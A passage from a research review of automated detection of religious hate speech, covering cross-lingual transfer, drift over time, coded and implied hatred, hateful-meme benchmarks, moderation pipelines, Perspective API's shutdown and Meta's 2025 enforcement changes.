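| English | German | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| English | Persian | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Training on English transferred poorly to Persian, although English has the most labelled data. Llama fine-tuned on English data did almost no better on the Persian posts than GPT-4o, an older LLM that scored 0.55 with no training on the task.

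Transfer tended to work better between similar languages. Scores had a correlation of 0.46 with a measure of grammatical and family similarity, 0.35 with overlap between the years when the posts were written, and −0.19 with the difference in the amount of hateful training data. These factors do not explain every strong result. A model trained on Indonesian scored 0.79 on Persian, almost as high as one trained on Arabic, although Indonesian is less similar to Persian than Arabic is and the Indonesian and Persian posts come from different years. Bokaei and colleagues read examples and found that training on Arabic or Urdu helped the model recognise religious and political hatred in Persian more than training on English or French did. They suggest shared culture may be part of the reason, but did not measure it.

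Each language has its own dataset, so the table can't separate the effect of language from the effects of topic and labelling rules. English, French, German and Spanish did well as a group, but their data come from collections that the same researchers assembled. The Arabic scores are hard to connect to religious hatred because the paper credits the tweets to Albadi and colleagues in one table and to another team in a second. It also lists 15,014 tweets, far more than the 6,000 that Albadi and colleagues collected.

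The team also trained on all 14 languages at once, which lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.64 for Persian and from 0.79 to 0.66 for Bengali, but raised it by 0.02 to 0.05 for English, French, German and Spanish. Training only on groups of languages that had transferred well to each other raised the average score by about 0.03 over training on the tested language alone, and no language's score fell. The team chose the groups using the results of the first experiment, so some of that gain may not carry over to new data.

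In a follow-up experiment, a version trained on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian posts, but no Arabic ones, scored 0.93 on Arabic, higher than the version trained on Arabic. A version trained on Persian alone had scored only 0.63. The 0.93 result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Tests on later posts

Most test sets come from the same months as the training posts, because researchers shuffle the posts before dividing them. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects detectors' scores in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They divided five collections at random, then by date, with the oldest 70% for training and the newest 15% for testing. They kept the share of abusive posts the same in each part, so a change in that share cannot explain the results. The table shows macro-F1 for encoder models.

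| Collection | Period covered | Random division | Division by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist and sexist tweets, English (Waseem and Hovy) | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 |
| Tweets about immigrants, Roma and Muslims, Italian | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 |
| Sexist posts, Chinese | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| Hateful tweets, Spanish | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| Abusive tweets, English (Founta and colleagues) | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 |

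The two collections with large falls in performance are also the two with many posts about Muslims, since most of Waseem and Hovy's "racist" tweets attack Islam or its followers. Performance hardly fell on the Chinese collection, even though it covers eight years, perhaps because it deals only with sexism and so has fewer topics. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on changes in hateful vocabulary, describes sharp falls over time as a consistent finding, but Jin and colleagues' results are more mixed.

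Time may not be the only cause of the largest fall. Jin and colleagues merged racist and sexist tweets into one class before sorting them by date, so the newest tweets may have contained a different mix of the two. A few people also wrote most of the abusive tweets, and a change in who was posting would look like a change over time. An LLM with no training on the collection scored higher on the newest tweets (0.715) than on the random test set (0.643), so the newest tweets were not harder in themselves. The encoder model's loss must therefore come from a mismatch with its training data.

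A simpler model can outperform a more complex one on later tweets. On the newest Italian tweets, logistic regression with word counts scored 0.717 and BERT scored 0.651, although the two had scored almost the same on the random test set.

Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, studied a detector in use on the Italian website Contro l'odio ("Against hatred"). The site mapped hate speech against migrants, Muslims and Roma every day, using a support vector machine trained on old tweets. The researchers trained the same kind of model and AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested both on roughly 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over the six months, F1 fell by 0.284 for the support vector machine and by 0.227 for AlBERTo.

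This decline is surprisingly fast, since the training tweets were already well over a year old at the start. Part of it is probably due to the share of tweets labelled hateful, which fell during the period. A lower share reduces precision and F1 even if a detector's error rates stay the same. Precision did fall, while recall tended to rise.

The topics also changed from month to month. In November and December 2018, many tweets were about a UN agreement on migration, and in January 2019 the main subject was a rescue ship that Italy had refused to let into its ports. Hateful tweets followed the news too. Verbs for drug dealing were prominent in November, and verbs for rape were prominent in December.

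### Does retraining help?

Florio and colleagues retrained both models, using either only the month before the test month or all the earlier months in the series. Both methods reduced the decline, and using all the earlier months generally worked better. Adding the tweets from 2015 to 2017 helped the support vector machine but made AlBERTo worse. The researchers recommend training AlBERTo on tweets no more than about six months older than the posts it will classify. That limit is a rough guess, because their monthly series was only six months long.

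Results from a longer period are harder to interpret. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 1,000 Persian tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022. They compared GPT-5, which was not trained on the task, with versions of Llama 3 trained on data from different years.

| Model | Tweets from 2013 | Tweets from 2022 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 | 0.579 | 0.884 | 0.748 |
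| Llama, trained on all years | 0.640 | 0.903 | 0.790 |
| Llama, trained on the same year as the test | 0.414 | 0.793 | 0.635 |
| GPT-5, no training | 0.599 | 0.906 | 0.680 |

GPT-5's scores differ between the two years as much as the scores in the first row do, so the large difference in that row doesn't by itself show a loss over time. The older tweets must be harder for some other reason. Bokaei and colleagues found that the older tweets had a more varied vocabulary and that fewer of them were hateful. Training on all years raised the score by 0.061 for 2013 and 0.019 for 2022, so covering the right period seems to have helped a little. Each year's test set had only about 200 tweets. Religion accounted for 6.4% of the hateful tweets and politics for 76%, so these results provide little evidence about religious hatred.

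Accuracy may also depend on whether a detector is tested on newer or older comments than those it was trained on. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of automated comment moderation, divided comments into four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. Accuracy fell much more on newer comments, which are what a platform always has to moderate. It fell little or not at all on older ones, perhaps because news coverage keeps referring back to old stories and their vocabulary.

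A base model pretrained on more recent text might help detectors handle later years without new labels. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) compared the 2019 RoBERTa with versions pretrained on text up to October and December 2022. Only three datasets showed a sharp improvement. One was Founta and colleagues' tweets, where macro-F1 rose by 25 points, possibly because the newer models' pretraining data included those tweets. Most of the datasets were several years old, so recent knowledge was unlikely to help much.

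LLMs have the same difficulty when a word changes its meaning. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on shifts in hate speech between 2017 and 2022. All the models had training data from 2021 or later, but their results varied widely from year to year. One example in the paper is "gammon", a kind of ham that became an insult in Britain. The researchers suggest that models rely on the older meaning because they have seen it more often. New code words for religious groups could cause similar errors.

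### Sudden events

Some changes happen too fast for yearly or even monthly retraining. In *No Time Like the Present*, classifiers trained on comments from before the COVID-19 pandemic lost considerable accuracy once it began, when hundreds of new stories brought new words. The pandemic also changed religious hatred. Steffen and colleagues collected German Telegram messages that compared mask rules to the yellow star, a comparison that could not have been in the training data of a detector trained in 2019.

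The Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 probably had a similar effect on detectors of antisemitism. In Wiedemann and Wehrend's Facebook data, accusations of genocide were negligible before the attacks and became the largest category afterwards. A classifier trained on earlier posts would have had few examples to learn from, and annotators disagree about which of these accusations are antisemitic. Wiedemann and Wehrend did not compare detectors trained before and after the attacks, so the effect on detectors is an inference from the change in the posts.

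A detector can become less precise when an event occurs or after it has passed, even if its error rates stay the same. In the first version of Indiana University's dataset, 19.6% of tweets containing "Jews" were antisemitic from May to August 2021, a period that included eleven days of fighting between Israel and Hamas. The share was 5.6% over the next four months. The precision of a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in both periods would have fallen from 80% to 49%. A monitoring group that checked its detector only in the first period would not have known that about half of its later flags were wrong.

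## Can detectors recognise coded, implied and visual hatred?

Some hateful posts contain no slur, insult or threat. Their meaning depends on what the reader already knows, and a detector needs the same knowledge to recognise them as hateful.

A coded term has both an ordinary meaning and a hateful one. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) quotes a post complaining that "globalists" want people "run by the elites". The hotel chain Hyatt uses the same word as a compliment to its club members. To understand the post, a reader must know that antisemites use "globalists" to mean Jews who supposedly have no loyalty to their own country.

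Other posts imply a stereotype without using a code word. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the headline "three Muslims convicted". The headline may be accurate, but a reader who knows that religion had nothing to do with the crime can see that it links Muslims to criminality. Recognising irony requires knowing about the speaker. The same paper quotes a tweet that begins "Horrors..." and says Disney will have to hire Americans. The writer is only pretending to be horrified, and in the context of a hate group, "Americans" means white people.

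A meme's meaning may depend on its picture and caption together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk. To recognise the insult, a reader has to know how skunks smell and connect that to the caption.

### Finding new coded terms from known ones

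Glossaries of coded terms go out of date quickly. Kikkisetti and colleagues therefore built a tool that suggests new antisemitic terms to human monitors. It relies on the idea that people use new codes in much the same contexts as old ones. The team searched Telegram, GETTR and other lightly moderated platforms for known terms such as "New World Order", which gave them 659 posts. The tool then works as follows:

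1. List the two- and three-word phrases in the posts, keep those with an above-average TF-IDF value, and take the 200 most frequent.
2. Remove duplicates, the original search terms and any phrase with an obvious word such as "Jewish". This left 94 phrases.
3. Use BERT to calculate an embedding for each phrase from the posts that contain it.
4. Measure how similar each embedding is to those of 14 known terms, and average the results.
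5. Mark the phrases whose average is above the median. Repeat this with ten different amounts of surrounding text, and label a phrase antisemitic if at least nine of the ten rounds mark it.

The similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

similarity = sum of (aᵢ × bᵢ) / (length of a × length of b).

For embeddings of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The team first trained BERT on 56,000 more posts to teach it the vocabulary of these platforms.

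The team judged 29 of the 94 phrases to be antisemitic. The tool found 24 of them and wrongly labelled about 14 others, which gives a precision of 0.63, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.72. It correctly identified "FEMA camps", which was not in the glossaries the team used and refers to a conspiracy theory that the US disaster agency plans to imprison citizens. It wrongly labelled "end game", which appeared in a post about concentration camps and a new world order. Appearing in similar contexts shows that a phrase belongs to antisemitic discussion, but not that it is a code for Jews.

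The scores may be too high. For phrases missing from the glossaries, the team searched the web for the phrase both alone and with the word "antisemitism", which makes a connection easier to find. Because the cutoff is the median, about half of the phrases also pass each round, however few of them are really coded. And because the tool ignores single words, it could not have found "globalist". It can give an analyst a shortlist, but a platform should not flag posts based on its suggestions, since many people use a phrase such as "deep state" without thinking of Jews.

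### Semi-coded terms for Muslims

Many of the terms in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* distort the words "Muslim" or "Islam" into insults, so a human reader can usually guess the target. Others, such as "Mohammedan" and the name "Abdul", are hateful only in some contexts. The researchers collected 63,628 posts in 2024 and 2025 and labelled about 2,040 of them. Of the posts collected, 85% came from the anonymous forum 4chan.

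They asked GPT-4, an older LLM, to rate posts containing five of the terms from 0 (no hatred of Muslims) to 1 (extreme hatred). They chose posts with little other abusive language. The average rating was 0.88, and *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* concludes that GPT-4 consistently recognises the slurs. But the published test statistics imply a sample of fewer than 50 posts, and the paper doesn't report testing harmless posts for comparison. A program that rated every text 0.88 would have had the same average. The result therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4 would flag harmless posts, such as a tribute to the Pakistani philanthropist Abdul Sattar Edhi that the paper quotes.

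The researchers also asked GPT-4 to sort posts into five themes.

| Theme | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhammad | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Islam as a religion | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Race | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Oppression of women | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Immigration | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

GPT-4 did best on posts about Muhammad, which tend to repeat the same accusation in the same words. Its recall was low for posts about immigrants and women because it often put them under the wrong theme. This does not mean that it missed the hatred, since the prompt had already identified every post as Islamophobic.

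In another test, Perspective API gave 350 Islamophobic posts an average toxicity score of 0.67 and 350 antisemitic posts an average of 0.40. The researchers had found the Islamophobic posts by searching for slurs and the antisemitic ones by searching for coded terms. That is a likelier explanation for the gap than the one they gave, that hatred of Muslims is more toxic. The comparison is better evidence that toxicity scores are a poor guide to coded hatred, since the antisemitic average was below the study's threshold of 0.5.

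### Implied hatred before and after LLMs

ElSherief and colleagues built their dataset from tweets posted between 2015 and 2017 by prominent US hate groups, including anti-Muslim and neo-Nazi groups. They removed tweets that contained slurs or swear words from a list, or that a classifier had labelled offensive. Crowd workers then judged 4,909 of the remaining tweets implicitly hateful and 13,291 not hateful. The team later added more examples of the rarer types of implied hatred. The table shows how well detectors separated implied hatred from non-hateful tweets.

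| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Support vector machine, word n-grams | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| BERT | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| BERT, with added training examples | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

These scores and the reported accuracy imply that about 36% of the test tweets were hateful. Flagging every tweet would therefore have given an F1 of 0.53, and Perspective API scored only slightly higher. Even a word-counting classifier trained on this kind of hatred beat it.

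ElSherief and colleagues read 100 of the hateful tweets that their best model had missed. A quarter of these involved misinformation or the framing of a group, as in the headline about convicted Muslims. Another 15% contained coded symbols, such as the triple brackets that antisemites put around a word to mark Jews. Giving BERT information from the database Wikidata about the people and groups named in each tweet did not help. A description of Islam does not explain why someone would mention it in a headline. The models also flagged too many harmless tweets containing words such as "Jew".

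Perspective API missed three-quarters of the toxic texts in ToxiGen, a dataset from 2022. A program generated the texts, so the dataset can include many examples of implied hatred, but a detector may score well on it just by learning the program's style.

LLMs already have much of the background knowledge that BERT lacked. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), an LLM writes background information about a post, and a detector takes both as input. When LLMs classify posts themselves, however, they often wrongly label them as hateful, as Patel and colleagues' eight models did with the sarcastic tweet about George Soros and Llama 3 8B did with many HateXplain posts. These models are small or no longer new, and better ones may make this mistake less often. Direct evidence is scarce. Fewer than a third of the studies in the review that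 Vergani summarises fully addressed implicit hate.

### How a model combines a picture with its caption

The simplest way to classify a meme is to score the picture and the caption separately and average the two scores. Suppose "love the way you smell today" is an insult over a picture of a skunk and "look how many people love you" is an insult over a picture of an empty desert, but both captions are harmless if the pictures are swapped. Averaging cannot classify all four memes correctly, because the two insulting memes contain the same pictures and captions as the two harmless ones, so each pair has the same total score. If both insulting memes score above the threshold, at least one harmless meme must too.

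A better model has to process the picture and caption together. *Beyond Hate* (2026) explains that a vision–language model turns the picture into tokens, adds them to the text tokens, and passes both to an LLM. A 336-by-336-pixel picture, cut into 14-by-14-pixel squares, becomes 576 tokens. Attention then lets the model connect the word "smell" with the squares that show the skunk.

### The Hateful Memes benchmark

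In 2020, Kiela and colleagues at Facebook released a dataset of 10,000 memes to test whether models can detect hate by combining a meme's picture and caption. Annotators rebuilt real memes with stock photographs. For many hateful memes, they also made harmless versions by changing only the picture or only the caption, so that a model could not succeed by using just one of them. The dataset's definition of hate speech includes attacks on people for their religion. Half of the test memes are hateful.

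| Classifier | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.4% | 0.58 |
| Caption only (BERT) | 62.8% | 0.69 |
| Average of separate scores | 63.2% | 0.69 |
| Best joint model (Visual BERT) | 69.5% | 0.75 |
| Trained people | 84.7% | – |

Some papers give a lower score for the best original model. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), by a team that came third among 3,173 participants in a contest based on the dataset, puts it at 64.7%.

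By 2026, most of the gap between models and people had closed. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, list earlier models with accuracies of up to 81.2%. Their own method trains a model first on background knowledge from Wikipedia, then on labelled memes, and finally again on the memes where its predictions were least certain. A small 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.1% before this training, 72.2% after ordinary training on the labelled memes and 80.2% with the full method. Training the same model to write an explanation before its answer gave only 67.0%.

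A high score on Hateful Memes does not guarantee that a model will classify other memes correctly. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made ten versions of each of 500 basic memes, changing only the group. The ten groups include Muslims and Jews. Models fine-tuned on Hateful Memes performed close to chance on the new set. Without further training, the models tested had a macro-F1 of 0.46 to 0.47, compared with about 0.49 for random guessing. Learning a small set of adjustments from only 500 of the new memes raised the score to between 0.72 and 0.75. Part of that gain may come from learning the habits of the four researchers who made and labelled every meme.

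General-purpose models also make mistakes without training for the task. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), the best of several recent models, Claude Opus 4.6, was 79% accurate on 354 memes from HarMeme, a collection of harmful memes not specifically about religion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) read the explanations four older models gave for their answers. One model, LLaVA-7B, identified Nazi soldiers in a meme joking about the Holocaust and classified it as hateful. When given three labelled examples of other memes, it described the same picture as a harmless old photograph of people.

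### Collections of memes about Jews and Muslims

*Hate Speech in Pixels* (2019) used 551 images from a Google search for "jew meme", 501 for "muslim meme" and 643 for "racist meme". The researchers labelled all of them hateful without checking each one, and labelled 3,325 memes from Reddit harmless. Their detector was 83.3% accurate using pictures and text, and 83.0% using pictures alone. The text may have added so little because images from the two sources looked different. These labels also train a detector to treat any meme about Muslims as hateful.

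*Subverting the Jewtocracy* (2021) presents a detector of antisemitism that combines a post's text with its image. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) covers hatred in general and provides more context by pairing 2,455 memes with the posts that accompanied them. The researchers can then test whether a model's answer changes when it is also given the post.

### Finer labels or more harmless memes?

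A detector can learn to associate a picture of a Muslim with hatred, just as a text classifier can with the word "Muslim". In *Labels or Input?*, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) tried two ways of improving small models on the Hateful Memes data. One was to replace the yes-or-no labels with ratings from 0 to 9 from GPT-4o-mini. The other was to add 2,479 harmless memes, based on hateful memes whose pictures were harmless. GPT-4o-mini wrote a neutral caption for each, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew a similar picture with the new caption.

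The table shows weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the two classes according to their size.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | InternVL2, prompted | 0.545 | 0.600 |
| Ratings | InternVL2, fine-tuned | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Harmless memes | RoBERTa (caption only) | 0.472 | 0.525 |
| Harmless memes | DeiT (picture only) | 0.526 | 0.520 |
| Harmless memes | Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.696 | 0.713 |

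Ratings helped InternVL2 when the researchers only prompted it, but made the fine-tuned version worse. Adding harmless memes was more promising, although the gain for the best model, Qwen2-VL, was within the margin of error. This also added about 1,500 memes to the training set, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. Singh and colleagues give no separate results for memes about religious groups, where the extra harmless examples might matter most.

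### AI-generated images, songs and videos

Image, music and video generators let people quickly turn old stereotypes into new material. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, examines 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026. Analysts found the posts with keywords and AI tools, then checked each one against the IHRA definition of antisemitism and two of CyberWell's own categories. To decide whether AI had made the content, they looked for platform labels, watermarks, visible flaws and statements by the people who posted it. AI-made content with none of these signs would be missing from the collection.

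Platforms removed 63.5% of the posts, including 87.3% of those that glorified, justified or called for violence against Jews. These figures imply that platforms removed about 52% of the rest. According to CyberWell, the posts that stayed online mostly relied on stereotypes, mockery or coded language. That fits the results for implied hatred in text, but removal is an imperfect measure of detection. CyberWell reports posts to platforms, so moderators may have removed some because of a complaint rather than because software found them. A platform may also have detected a post and decided that its rules allowed it.

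The collection is too small and selective to show how common such content is. Copies of one song celebrating attacks on Tel Aviv make up a significant share of it, and only about 25 of the posts came from X. But the collection does show that detectors need to handle more than captioned still images. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube supplied 79% of the posts, and the material included songs, fake news broadcasts and imitation film trailers. For these, a detector may have to combine speech, music, video and on-screen text, a combination the meme benchmarks do not test.

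## How do platforms use detectors, and what do their errors cost?

Large platforms usually run fast software on every post and send only the suspicious ones to slower models and human reviewers. When this system makes a mistake, the platform either leaves up an attack on a religious group or removes a lawful post. The platform's settings largely determine which error happens more often.

### From a cheap filter to an appeal

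A moderation system might first run a small classifier, then have an LLM check the posts it flags. Suppose 1% of posts are hateful and the classifier is the detector from the earlier examples, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose also that the LLM correctly flags 90% of the hateful posts it receives and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Posts | Hateful | Harmless | Share hateful |
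|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| After the classifier | 57,500 | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| After the LLM | 12,150 | 7,200 | 4,950 | 59% |

The LLM processes fewer than 6% of the posts, and human reviewers receive about a fifth as many posts as the classifier alone would send them. But recall falls to 72%, and the 2,000 hateful posts that the classifier missed never reach the LLM or a reviewer. In practice, the gain in precision would probably be smaller, because harmless posts that a classifier flags by mistake are likely to be hard for an LLM to classify too.

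LLMs can also shorten review queues. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes using them to take posts out of the queues when the models are highly confident that a post breaks no rule. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but a hateful post that an LLM wrongly clears leaves the queue before a reviewer sees it.

The thresholds should depend on how much harm each error does. If p is the probability that a post is hateful, the expected cost of leaving it up is p × the cost of a missed attack. The expected cost of deleting it is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful deletion. Deletion is the better choice when

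p > cost of wrongful deletion / (cost of wrongful deletion + cost of missed attack).

If a wrongful deletion is four times as bad as a missed insult, the platform should delete posts that score above 0.8. If a missed threat of violence is nine times as bad as a wrongful deletion, it should delete posts that score above 0.1. Human review adds a third option. Suppose the platform gives a missed attack a weight of 1, a wrongful deletion 4 and a review 0.2, and reviewers are always right. It should then leave up posts that score below 0.2, delete those above 0.95 and send the rest to reviewers. The weights are value judgements, and the calculation works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual probability that a post is an attack.

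Appeals mainly correct wrongful deletions, because a user whose post is deleted can ask for it back. When a post attacking people stays up, they first have to see it and report it. A low number of appeals is weak evidence of accuracy, since many users never appeal wrong decisions. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform cannot leave these decisions entirely to software.

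### The rise and closure of Perspective API

Many smaller sites relied on Perspective API instead of building their own system. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the service in 2017. A site sent in a comment and received scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and "identity attack" (hateful comments about someone's identity). The service was free and covered 18 languages. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media.

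Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026. It explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. A site that switches will have to choose its thresholds again, because detectors score on different scales.

Researchers depended on the service too. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other detectors, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter language models' training data. The other 18 were critiques. The team argues that the tool was never fit for such a central role, partly because toxicity is not the same as hate speech. Toxicity can include a rude comment about a referee but may exclude a polite denial of the Holocaust.

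Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving each version a number. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a ranking of 37 language models changed, although the texts were the same. A researcher using the service to track abuse over several years could have mistaken such an update for an improvement in people's behaviour.

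The scores were also easy to misread. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If b is the share of toxic posts in a real stream, a score that was accurate on the balanced collection converts as follows:

odds that the post is toxic = score / (1 − score) × b / (1 − b).

When 1% of posts are toxic, a score of 0.8 gives odds of 4 × 1/99, or a probability of about 4%.

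*How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) tested the service on 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter, of which 679 expressed or discussed antisemitism. The median identity attack score was 0.70 for those posts and 0.33 for the others. This gap overstates how well the service detects antisemitism, because about a quarter of the 679 posts criticised antisemitism, and these tended to score highest. A sentence calling the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.79 for toxicity, while "The Holocaust did not happen" scored 0.13.

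At a threshold of 0.5, the service would have missed about a third of the explicitly antisemitic posts and more than half of the posts that used codes or misused the memory of the Holocaust. The researchers also took 89 posts that were openly hostile to Jews and replaced words for Jews with common codes, or added a hashtag. The table shows how many posts still scored above 0.5.

| Change | Identity attack | Toxicity |
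|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 69 |
| "Zionist" | 84 | 59 |
| "Globalist" | 73 | 49 |
| "Satanist Freemason" | 86 | 76 |
| Triple brackets around the word | 85 | 66 |
| "#Juden" (Jews) added at the end | 87 | 73 |

Writing "globalist" would have got 20 of the 69 toxic posts past a filter. The hashtag had the opposite effect, especially on short posts, which fits other tests that found oversensitivity to group names. Jigsaw kept updating the model, so the version running in 2026 may behave differently. Nobody will be able to repeat the test after December.

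Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help researchers check old results but not score new posts. They found no replacement with both fixed versions and a clear definition of what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without users choosing a new version. For new projects, they recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers. They also concede that Jigsaw disclosed more than its competitors, so Perspective's long list of known faults does not make it worse than tools that nobody can inspect.

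### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta publishes more figures on hate speech enforcement than most platforms, and they show how much enforcement depends on the operator's choices. Until 2025, Meta's software looked for every kind of violation. On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that it would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that Meta would act on the rest only after users reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content". Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct at the same time.

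Meta then switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before removing a post. The number of posts it acted on for hateful conduct fell sharply.

| Quarter | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 5.8 million | 7.4 million |
| January–March 2025 | 3.4 million | – |
| July–September 2025 | 1.2 million | – |
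| October–December 2025 | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |

The figures come from The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and Dominican Republic Post's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article.

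Meta's main justification was that its systems had been deleting too many harmless posts. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. If that rate also applied to hateful conduct, between 0.6 and 1.2 million of the 5.8 million actions on Facebook were wrong. Actions fell by 4.6 million by the third quarter of 2025, so avoiding all those mistakes would explain at most about a quarter of the fall. Most of the rest would be posts that broke the old rules. Either the new rules allow such posts, nobody reported them, or people posted fewer of them.

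The public figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. In July 2026 Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, testified before an Australian royal commission on antisemitism. Asked for a plausible explanation of the 79% fall on Facebook, he replied, "I truly don't know", according to The Jerusalem Post. He agreed that some violating posts might stay up because no one reports them, and said Meta was monitoring this carefully.

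Meta also points to prevalence, an estimate of how often users see content that breaks the rules. A spokesman quoted in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) said that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. In principle, prevalence is better evidence than removal counts because it includes posts that neither software nor users found. But it depends on the rules in force, so a post that counted as hateful in 2024 may no longer count.

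Prevalence estimates also depend on the people or models that label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed most of an apparent rise in nudity, violent content and bullying to new reviewer training and workflows. Meta has since announced that it will use AI to measure prevalence. If a similar model also enforces the rules, an attack that both models miss would be neither removed nor counted in the prevalence estimate.

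### A high proactive rate with unknown recall

Platforms often cite their proactive rate, the share of removals made before any user reported the content. Facebook's rate for hate speech was 24% when the company first published such reports and 95% by the second quarter of 2020, according to AdExchanger. TikTok has reported 96.3% for the last quarter of 2025. That figure is almost certainly also a share of removals, although Dominican Republic Post describes it as a share of "all hate speech", which TikTok could calculate only if it knew about every hateful post.

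Suppose software finds 9,500 hateful posts and user reports lead to the removal of another 500. The proactive rate is 95%. The software's recall would be 79% if the platform had 12,000 hateful posts in total, but under 5% if it had 200,000. If users became discouraged and their reports led to only 100 removals, the proactive rate would rise to 99% even though the software had found no more posts.

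To estimate recall, a platform would have to label a random sample of all posts, including those it left up, and count how many of the hateful ones its software had flagged. Meta already labels samples to measure prevalence, so it could publish recall estimates for each language and type of target.

The EU's DSA requires platforms to describe their automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by EU language. An error rate based on successful appeals would omit every hateful post that the software missed. Reports of government orders are also an incomplete record of illegal hatred. When an authority orders Facebook to act on a post, Meta first checks the post against the platform's own policies and removes it if it breaks them (Meta, 2025). If it does not, Meta considers whether the order is valid before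 restricting the post in that country.

The EU's revised code of conduct on illegal hate speech became part of the DSA framework in January 2025. Its signatories, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, agreed to review at least two-thirds of the notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. This target measures how platforms respond to complaints, and a platform could meet it even if its software found nothing, because the organisations have already found the posts.

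### Hatred that stays up and lawful speech that comes down

Meta now relies more on reports, so how it responds to them matters more. In January and February 2026, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) reported hateful and extremist content on Instagram. The platform removed 7% of it, according to Israel National News. The ADL decided what counted as hateful or extremist, and some of the content may have been legal and within Meta's looser rules. Even so, 7% is low enough to cast doubt on reporting as a substitute for automated detection. The result is weak evidence about the recall of Meta's software, because people had already found the posts.

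Wrongful removals also affect people who oppose hatred. Good told the royal commission that, after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Jewish communities had complained to him that Meta was removing their posts against antisemitism. He acknowledged that the company's systems had affected this counter-speech. Detectors can make this kind of mistake, as Perspective did when it gave a high score to the sentence condemning the Holocaust.

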